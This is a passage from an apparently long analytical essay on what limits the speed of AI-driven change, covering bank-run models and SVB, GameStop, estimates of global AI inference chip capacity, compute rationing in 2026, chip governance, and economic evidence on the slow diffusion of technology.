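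| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5–10 | 6–11% |
| Signature | March 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |

By this measure, SVB lost deposits about six times as fast as Continental Illinois and 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. Averaging over many days hides the worst day, so the gap between peak days is probably smaller. But the table leaves out the withdrawals that customers had already scheduled for SVB's second day, worth another 62% of deposits.

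### Why it can pay to leave first

A bank makes loans that last years but promises its depositors their money at any time. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how this can make it reasonable for each depositor to join a run, even at a sound bank.

Suppose 100 customers each deposit $1,000. The bank lends it all out for a year at 10%, and if it has to sell loans early, it gets 80 cents on the dollar. To pay one customer $1,000, it must sell $1,250 of loans.

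- If nobody leaves, the loans grow to $110,000, or $1,100 each.
- If 26 people leave, the remaining loans grow to $74,250, which gives the other 74 slightly more than $1,000 each.
- If 27 leave, the other 73 get slightly less than $1,000 each.
- If everyone tries to leave at once, the bank raises only $80,000. The first 80 get their money in full, and the last 20 get nothing.

A customer should wait if she expects 26 or fewer others to withdraw, and withdraw if she expects 27 or more. Waiting and withdrawing are both self-sustaining, since each customer does best by doing what she expects the others to do. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because an insured customer gets her $1,000 whatever the others do. SVB doesn't fit the pure model, because it had real losses, which gave its depositors a reason to worry before anyone else withdrew.

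The model shows that a run can happen but not how one starts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter supplied a mechanism in 1978 with his threshold model of crowds. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, so an observer who knew only the averages could not have predicted which crowd would riot.

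In the same model, slowing each person down helps when people act one after another. Suppose the 100 people are depositors, and each withdraws only after the one before. The run lasts about four days if each person takes an hour to notice the last withdrawal and act on it, and less than two hours if each takes a minute. A rule that made everyone wait an hour would therefore give the bank days to respond. But if one investor advises all 100 at once to withdraw, they all wait the same hour and withdraw together.

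### Tweets and banking apps

A message that a whole community reads spreads more like a broadcast than a chain. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's part in the distress that spread to other regional banks after SVB's run. They ranked banks by their exposure to Twitter before the run. Those in the top third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run, and neither losses on bonds nor uninsured deposits explained the difference. Banks with more exposure also lost more uninsured deposits that quarter.

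An earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), reports that the volume of talk about a bank predicted its stock market losses hour by hour. Negative tweets had a stronger effect when they contained words related to contagion and came from members of the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors.

Measuring exposure before the run makes it less likely that people were tweeting only because the bank was already in trouble. But most of the results concern share prices, and investors can sell a bank's shares without any depositor moving money. The association between tweets and withdrawals is measured over a whole quarter, which is too coarse to show that the tweets caused the withdrawals.

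Banking apps make it easier to act on such messages, but their clearest measured effect is on slower withdrawals. In *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024) found that when interest rates rose and customers could earn more elsewhere, deposits flowed out faster at banks with mobile apps and brokerage services, which let customers buy investments. The data cover about 4,000 American banks from 2010 to 2022, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches. In a bank walk, customers don't panic but move their savings to a better rate when they get round to it, and the app shortens the time that takes.

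The size of the threat to banks is less settled. In the 2023 version of the paper, Koont and colleagues estimated that the deposit franchise, the value a bank gets from customers who accept less than market interest, was 40% lower at banks with digital brokerage than at traditional ones. In the later version, they call the effect on this value ambiguous because digital banks also spend less to serve each customer. They still conclude that digital banking makes banks less stable.

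### Phones or a few large depositors

The St. Louis Fed doubts that technology explains most of the speed in 2023. Large companies could already withdraw money electronically in the late 1970s, and an official at the time described the run on Continental Illinois as "lightning fast". Smartphones probably saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two at most. On this account, the depositors had changed. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries, while SVB's shared venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw their money. In terms of the variance formula for the million commuters, SVB had few depositors (a small *N*) and their decisions were highly correlated (a high ρ).

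Account records support much of this. The FDIC staff study *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (May 2026) examined individual transactions at SVB, Signature and First Republic. By 17 March 2023, 74% of SVB's top depositors had run, compared with 23% of the smallest fifth, according to BID Daily Newsletter's *What the FDIC's New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026). Wire transfers accounted for 87% of the bank's $89.9 billion net outflow. American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023* reported that the largest depositors were more likely to run even after allowing for insurance, and that many companies emptied the accounts they used for daily business. Retail customers whose deposits were fully insured stayed, and at SVB their balances grew.

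Small customers also had phones and Twitter, but insurance had removed most of their reason to run, so a fast way to withdraw was evidently not enough. The comparison with 1984 can't separate the effect of shared backers from that of social media, because Continental's depositors had neither. Payment records in a New York Fed study, described by Liberty Street Economics (2024), show that the runs at other banks were also close together, concentrated on Friday 10 March and Monday 13 March. Large uninsured deposits probably determined which banks were vulnerable, while fast communication was part of the reason so many depositors left on the same day.

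SVB is a poor model for a billion users of AI, though, because most of their decisions are small. In the four-factor formula, the SVB run had few operators, and each action had an enormous effect.

### GameStop and a crowd of small buyers

The surge in the shares of GameStop, an American video-game retailer, involved far more people and far smaller sums. In January 2021 the price rose from under $20 to a peak of more than $480. Some investment funds had sold the shares short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Users of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets encouraged one another to buy, which raised the price and threatened the funds with heavy losses.

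Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reported on the episode that October. The number of accounts trading the shares each day had grown from roughly ten thousand at the start of January to several hundred thousand near the peak. A popular explanation was a short squeeze, in which short sellers rush to buy shares back and drive the price higher. The staff found that short sellers did buy, but made only a small part of all purchases, and that other buyers kept the price high after the effect of the short sellers' buying would have worn off.

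Rising prices gave people who had never opened the forum a signal to act on, much as each withdrawal does in the threshold model. A limit on orders would have held back the most active traders, but the SEC's count of accounts suggests that newcomers mattered a great deal.

The effective limit was on total trading. On 28 January several brokers restricted purchases of the shares because the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers until a trade is complete, had demanded more collateral from them as the risk grew. The restrictions angered customers, who could still sell but not buy, and the price fell steeply.

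### Faster turnover with bounded attention

GameStop filled the news for a few weeks and then gave way to other things. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues studied this kind of turnover in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), using Twitter hashtags, film ticket sales, Google searches and a century of books, among other records. Popular topics rose and fell more steeply in later years, while their peaks stayed about as high. The time a leading hashtag spent among the 50 most used fell by about a third between 2013 and 2016.

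In one model, topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. When people produce and consume material faster, they exhaust each topic sooner and move to the next. A community can therefore change subject more often even though no member can attend to more at once.

This comes close to testing whether a limit on each person limits the whole, but people in the model also get through more material. In half an hour, a reader may see ten long articles or a hundred short posts. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also didn't find the speed-up in Wikipedia articles or scientific papers, which suggests that it depends on how a medium rewards novelty.

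### Shared models and agents that move money

Financial regulators have applied the lesson about similar depositors to AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. It was also concerned about dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. In a speech that February, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, suggested that AI agents told to maximise profit might herd into the same strategies and feed bubbles and crashes.

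A customer might tell an AI agent that manages her savings to move her money whenever her bank looks unsafe, and that single approval could go unused for years. If a million people gave the same instruction to agents built on one model, the agents could all reach the same conclusion from the same news. Requiring customers to confirm each transfer would help only a little, because a million people would receive the request in the same minute.

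Identical agents could make some runs less likely. In the example with 100 depositors, suppose all the agents correctly work out that withdrawing makes sense only if at least 27 others withdraw. If five nervous customers withdraw by hand, no agents follow, whereas in Granovetter's mixed crowd those five might have set off the rest. But once 27 have withdrawn, every agent withdraws at once, and the bank has no time between the first warning and the last withdrawal. Agents could also correctly tell insured customers that they don't need to withdraw.

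Bank walks, in which depositors gradually move their money to accounts that pay more, may be more likely than bank runs. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay little because moving them is a nuisance, and an AI agent that checked rates every night and moved the money for them would remove that nuisance.

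## How much AI activity the world's chips can support

An agent that looks up savings rates every night doesn't have to wait for its owner, but it needs a chip to run on. The inference capacity of the world's chips therefore limits AI activity, however quickly people approve it. This limit is the easiest to estimate, because engineers know how fast a chip works and roughly how many exist.

### Epoch AI's calculation

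The most detailed public estimate is *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could write if they all ran the same model. Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Epoch counted two versions of Blackwell. By the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, which provided roughly 40% of the world's computing power for AI. The model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Outsiders can download it, so they know it contains about a trillion numbers that take up 500 gigabytes of memory.

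Epoch modelled a rack of 72 chips that serves many users at once, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back.

1. The chips read the whole input in one go. This takes a lot of arithmetic, about one millisecond per user, but little movement of data.
2. They write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they have to fetch the entire model from memory again. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data can move out of memory, limits this stage. Fetching 500 gigabytes takes about 0.87 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token answer needs 0.87 seconds of fetching however many users share it. Each user adds half a millisecond for data about their own text.

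Writing also needs some arithmetic, about half a millisecond per user. Since one stage mainly occupies the arithmetic circuits and the other the memory, a rack can read the next group's requests while it writes answers for the current group. A round then lasts as long as the slower of these two:

arithmetic: 1.5 milliseconds × users

memory: 869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × users

With 100 users, memory is slower. The round takes 0.92 seconds, and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, the two times are equal, and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that only makes everyone wait longer.

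Refinements brought the figure to a little over 600,000. Epoch then compared its formulas with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model of the same design. The formulas fit best if the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second for a rack of the older version. About 48,000 racks of both versions could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second.

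With 25,000 tokens of input the total falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 0.5 billion. Longer inputs need much more computation because the model relates each token to the ones before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the arithmetic. Long inputs are typical of agents.

The 40-fold range comes from input length, and each figure is also uncertain. Before the adjustment, Epoch's formulas predicted speeds five times too high on average, though the error was smaller in the fastest tests. Even the largest tests were much smaller than a full rack, so the totals are extrapolated. Epoch also treated each request as a single exchange. Agents can often reuse stored work from earlier steps, so the figure for long inputs is probably too low.

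### When demand would catch up

Nobody counts the world's demand for output tokens, so Epoch estimated it from other figures. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, about 130 million of those were output. A rough estimate for all providers is four times as high, or only about 3% of the 20 billion.

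Epoch's other approach was to estimate demand from the heaviest users, software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch estimates is about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If all of the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used it at one of these rates, demand would be about 0.2 billion tokens a second at Meta's rate or 4 billion at Apple's. The higher figure is generous, because the $300 is an allowance and most engineers may never spend it. Both figures leave out everyone who isn't an engineer.

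Epoch estimates that capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of capacity to demand falls by a factor of about 2.9 (10/3.4) each year. If capacity is now five times demand, at these rates it will be about 1.7 times demand in a year, and demand will catch up in about a year and a half.

The date when demand catches up with supply depends heavily on the assumptions. If demand started at 0.2 billion, it would take more than four years to catch up. If demand grew sevenfold a year, as Google's token total nearly did in the year to May 2026, it would catch up in about two years and three months. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, 4 billion is already eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply.

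Capacity may also grow more slowly than it has so far. The five largest cloud companies tripled their capital spending between 2024 and 2026, but the 50 or so largest makers of chips and related equipment raised theirs by only half, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, and its owner risks bankruptcy if customers don't appear. Memory makers had already sold most of their 2026 output by the spring, and local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. A Stanford course page also applies Liebig's law of the minimum, under which usable computing power grows only as fast as the slowest of chips, memory, energy and networks. If capacity doubled each year while demand grew tenfold, a fivefold surplus would last one year.

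### Seventy-two actions per approval, or fewer than two

Suppose an AI action takes 1,000 output tokens, about 750 words, and people give 24 billion approvals a day, as in the earlier example. The world's chips then limit how many actions the average approval can cover.

| Input per action | Output tokens per second | Actions per day | Actions per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.7 trillion | 72 |
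| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 518 billion | 22 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 43 billion | 1.8 |

If each approval set off 50 actions, the world's chips could keep up only when the inputs were short. With the longest inputs, they could carry out an average of only 1.8 actions per approval. A rule that halved everyone's approvals might not reduce the total number of actions then, because the same chips could carry out 3.6 actions for each remaining approval.

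Two large corrections to these figures roughly cancel. Blackwell chips are only 40% of the world's supply, so including the rest would multiply the figures by up to 2.5. But AI companies also need chips to develop new models. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy who co-founded Epoch, told *Scientific American* for "What is the AI compute crunch" that recent reports put the share for research and development at something like 60%. That leaves about 40% of the total for users.

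The daily averages also overstate how many actions the chips can support during busy hours, because capacity left unused at night can't be saved for the morning. If all the work fell within the same eight hours, the chips could support only a third as many actions, or 24 per approval with short inputs and 0.6 with long ones. Time zones spread the load, so the actual reduction is smaller.

If chip capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and the number of users grows 1.8-fold, the number of actions the chips could support per approval would nearly double each year.

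### Rationing in the spring of 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster in peak hours and stopped some outside programs from drawing on flat-rate plans. A few weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for the model's thinking.

Other companies were short of chips too. OpenAI dropped its video app Sora, partly to free computing power for programming and business products, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The hourly price of renting a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Anthropic's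 service for developers was available 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which means nearly 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that software companies typically promise. GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its programming bot on 20 April.

We would expect these signs when chips are the binding limit. But Epoch's figures suggest there were enough chips for short requests, so the shortage probably mostly affected long agent sessions and the busiest hours.

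Anthropic's allowances were a kind of per-person limit, and they didn't stop the company's growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April. The allowances applied to subscribers, but about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who paid by the token, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Those customers could keep going after a subscriber had to stop.

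Heim explained that flat rates for AI are hard to sustain because someone who uses it ten times as much costs about ten times as much to serve, whereas a heavy email user costs the provider little more than a light one. He thought companies were rationing so that everyone could use the product, and that they would eventually raise prices.

### Cheaper chips by the end of the year

Chip rental prices kept climbing until the autumn. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that the price of renting a B200, a Blackwell model, had risen 120% since January. Even six-year-old chips cost more than at the start of the year, though chips normally lose value with age.

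Some multi-year rents then fell by 30–40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays reporting by The Information. The hourly price of a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI start-ups quietly trying to rent out computing power they had already rented.

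Part of the new supply came from a change in American law. The US government announced on 16 November that data centres in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil would need a licence to buy advanced American chips if they provided substantial capacity to Chinese customers, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Owners who had bought chips for that trade began looking for other customers. The change can't fully explain the fall in prices, because Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute tracks rents, said prices had started falling in October.

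The drop in rental prices looks small beside the rise before it. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Jain's index for the B300, another Blackwell model, rose from $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 in late November. That last price was 7% below October's but 58% above the price a year earlier. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites a TechCrunch report that the main rental indices had stayed fairly stable, which would suggest that capacity was poorly distributed among companies more than it was oversupplied. The indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies, though, and provide little information about the giants that dominate demand.

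Some buyers were still short of computing capacity. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that rent capacity and resell it were having more trouble getting enough. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that the price of renting capacity in India had risen 20–70% in a year and that start-ups were signing three-year contracts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still called the world's computing infrastructure badly underbuilt, but his company benefits when others build more of it.

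### Whether people's working hours are the tighter limit

Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, point to a different limit: employees' working hours. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the findings, Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock without people, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work during working hours.

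This is some of the best evidence that human pace still limits total AI activity. If chips had been the only limit, companies would have had reason to move work to the weekend, when capacity was idle. But a fall in Sunday's share doesn't prove that agents are doing less on their own. The heaviest users in 2025 may have been enthusiasts who worked at weekends, and the ordinary office staff who joined later would lower the share even if the enthusiasts' agents never stopped. Ramp's customers are also only one group of businesses, and don't include the billion people using chatbots at home.

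Spending growth has slowed as well. Businesses on Ramp spent 42% more on tokens in July 2026 than in June, but their spending grew only 1.5% across August and September, although their token use kept rising. The price firms actually paid per token fell 41% between March and early September, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

Many people had expected cheap tokens to raise demand enough to use all the chips' capacity, through the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using in more places. As late as June, Fortune (2026) cited the paradox to explain why spending on language models had risen while the price of a token fell by more than 90%.

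How much cheaper tokens increase use depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of exactly one, a 41% fall in price would raise token use by about 70% and leave spending unchanged. Demirer estimates short-run elasticities just above one. Lisk (2026) estimates an average of 0.78 from OpenRouter's data, which would mean that price cuts reduce spending. These estimates reflect how customers choose among existing uses, so they may miss new uses that appear over several years. They still suggest that cheaper tokens alone would not increase demand tenfold each year.

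### A ceiling that rises with efficiency

Inference capacity also depends on software. Speculative decoding, for example, lets a small model predict several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the predictions in one pass. Epoch estimates that this technique raises a rack's overall output by 60% to 100%. Smaller models increase capacity further because the chips have less data to fetch for each token.

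Customers already rely on weaker models. The blogger whoisnnamdi found in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that most tokens on OpenRouter come from models well below the best available. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says that a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work and that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. This helps explain how token prices could fall while chip rents rose. Phillips also points to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not last.

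Epoch therefore expects no general shortage even if there is a crunch. Large models would become more expensive, and companies would reserve them for work that customers will pay for, such as programming. Everyone else would use smaller models that soon match today's best. Chips would then limit total AI use much less than a fixed limit of 0.5 or 20 billion tokens would, and access to the strongest models would depend mostly on price. If a start-up in India and a bank in New York wanted the same number of tokens during a shortage, the bank would be more likely to get them.

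A limit on tokens is also a poor limit on AI's effects, because some large effects take few tokens. If agents had written 1,000 tokens for each of the roughly 800 large withdrawals that could have made up Silicon Valley Bank's worst day, a single rack could have produced the text in two seconds. A nightly check of savings rates for all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, at 1,000 tokens each, would take the Blackwell chips one minute with short inputs and 40 minutes with the longest. Chip capacity would hardly slow a bank walk, in which depositors gradually move their money to get better rates, but it could stop a billion people from each running a programming agent all day.

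### Governing AI through chips

People who want to regulate AI are interested in chips because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments can detect large quantities of chips, count them and keep them from particular buyers, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. They suggested governments could use chips to learn who is developing powerful systems, steer resources towards useful work and enforce rules. They also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

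A cap on chips would limit total AI activity in a way that a cap on each person's use can't. If a government froze the number of chips, more users or broader approvals would have to share the same capacity. But the freeze would weaken as software improved. If the number of tokens each chip could produce doubled every year, the country's capacity would be eight times as large after three years.

The controls in force in 2026 were instead meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. They show that a government can change who gets computing power within weeks. A rack of B300s that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Under pressure from American lawmakers, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to give at least 51% of their services to customers from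 outside China. The chips that Chinese customers could no longer rent became available to others, so the rule moved capacity between countries without clearly reducing the world's total.

Companies can move chips between serving users and training models. Demand from users peaks while people are awake, but training can run at any hour. If a per-person limit cut the number of requests, a company could use the idle chips to train its next model.

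## How fast organisations turn AI use into economic change

A company with all the computing power it wants still has to work out what its staff should do differently. It may have to retrain them, change who checks what, rewrite contracts and move records out of old systems. Economists call these efforts complementary investment, because a new technology pays off only when combined with them. If they take years, the economy changes slowly, however quickly people approve AI output.

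### Forty years of electric motors

Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electricity. Thomas Edison built his first power stations in the early 1880s, and electric motors were driving machinery soon afterwards. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* by the economic historian Paul David (1990). David was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, and he saw a precedent in the dynamo, which generates electricity.

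A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, which kept turning even when only one of them was in use. The first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. Devine thought the energy savings mattered less than the greater output factories got from the same labour and equipment. Owners could build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War.

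Many factory owners had good reason to wait because they had already paid for a steam plant that still worked, so the gains from electricity alone had to cover the full cost of a new factory. David found that young, fast-growing industries electrified first because they were building new plants anyway. A limit of one new motor a month would have made little difference to owners who hadn't yet worked out how to use a second.

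### Spending that productivity figures miss

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) trace the delay between adopting a technology and seeing measured productivity rise partly to what statisticians count. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop making units to redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so the firm looks 10% less productive, although it has also produced a better way of working. A few years later, the same 100 people make 120 units. Statisticians count the whole increase as a gain in efficiency, although part of it is the return on the earlier investment in redesigning the work.

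Measured productivity therefore starts out too low and later rises too fast, in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If each extra dollar of computers goes with three extra dollars of market value, they infer that the other two reflect things missing from the accounts, such as training and the cost of adjusting to the new equipment. After adjusting for hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The effect of AI was still small but growing.

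Share prices also reflect investors' hopes and a company's market power, so some of that value may not be investment. The theory is also hard to test early on, because it predicts flat productivity while firms are reorganising, and productivity would also be flat if the technology were useless. The J-curve makes productivity figures a poor early sign of the total rate of change, since organisations may have been changing for years before the figures move.

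### Weak links

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI does half of it ten times faster. That half drops from five hours to 30 minutes, but the rest still takes five hours, so the whole job takes 5.5 hours and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would only go twice as fast. This limit is Amdahl's law again. Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call the steps that stay slow "weak links".

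How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it can't make up for it at all, just as a restaurant that can print menus for nothing serves no more dinners. At one or above, an unlimited supply of one task could raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. Output would be multiplied by

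(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the increase in output for two cases. The first covers the tasks that software now performs, about 2% of the American economy. The second covers all the mental work that someone could do remotely on a computer, an estimated third of the economy.

| σ | Software tasks | All such mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

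Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of only about 18% from infinite productivity in a third of the economy. The gain is small partly because the exercise assumes that all other workers and machines stay where they are and that those replaced do no new work. If all the replaced workers and equipment could move to the remaining tasks, the same model would give a gain of about 78%. The actual gain would probably fall between the two, since some former accountants could become nurses, but not all of them, and not within a year.

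These are one-off gains. Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over time in an economy where automation helps to produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means only that the model no longer describes a real economy, but the two cases show how strongly growth depends on the speed of automation.

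That speed is the least certain part of the calculation. Jones and Tonetti's draft is preliminary, and they obtained their history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. When they halved the rates ChatGPT gave, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 for private business.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti assume automation will come too late. The blog quotes growth of 13% by 2040 from their fastest scenario, slightly higher than in the March draft, and expects at least 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation*,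 a 2023 review, says that even if regulation or a preference for human work kept large parts of the economy from being automated, the temporary gains elsewhere would still be massive. It rates explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

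Estimates for a single decade differ widely too. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14.4%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his choice of data and estimated 0.7 points a year, which compounds to about 7% over the decade. Both estimates are now dated because they drew on studies of tools that came before today's agents. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes a similar view to Acemoglu's, based on a newer argument by Jones that growth can stay modest for at least a decade or two even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

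### Seventeen times the code and a third more releases

Software firms adopted AI early, and they keep detailed records of each step between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people had such tools. The table gives their estimates for someone who uses all three generations of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes.

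| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review, combine and release the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

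Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would raise their commits even if the tool had no effect. To check, the researchers ran the same comparison for Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23% in commits, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from timing, but probably not most of it. The data leave out software that companies write for internal use and provide little information about quality.

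The effect of a per-person limit on releases depends heavily on which step it applies to. Commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold. If the same relation held in reverse, a rule that cut commits by a fifth would cut releases by only 5% or 6%. But if the rule made the people who review and release code approve a fifth less, releases might fall by nearly a fifth, because that step already limits them.

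Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

### Managers and workers

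Other industries have no records as detailed as GitHub's, so researchers rely on surveys. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit didn't rise. The effects could still have grown at firms that already reported them, and the J-curve predicts flat profits while companies are paying for the change.

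Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may be overestimating or underestimating AI's effects, because few firms measure what it contributes.

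Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official data on earnings and hours, which are less open to wishful thinking than self-reports. Most employers encouraged the use of chatbots, and users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time. Yet earnings and recorded hours didn't measurably change, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study is good evidence that chatbots could spread through workplaces without quickly changing pay. However, it ends before AI agents were common, and Danish wages, which unions and employers largely negotiate, may respond slowly to any change.

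### The case for slow diffusion, and the replies

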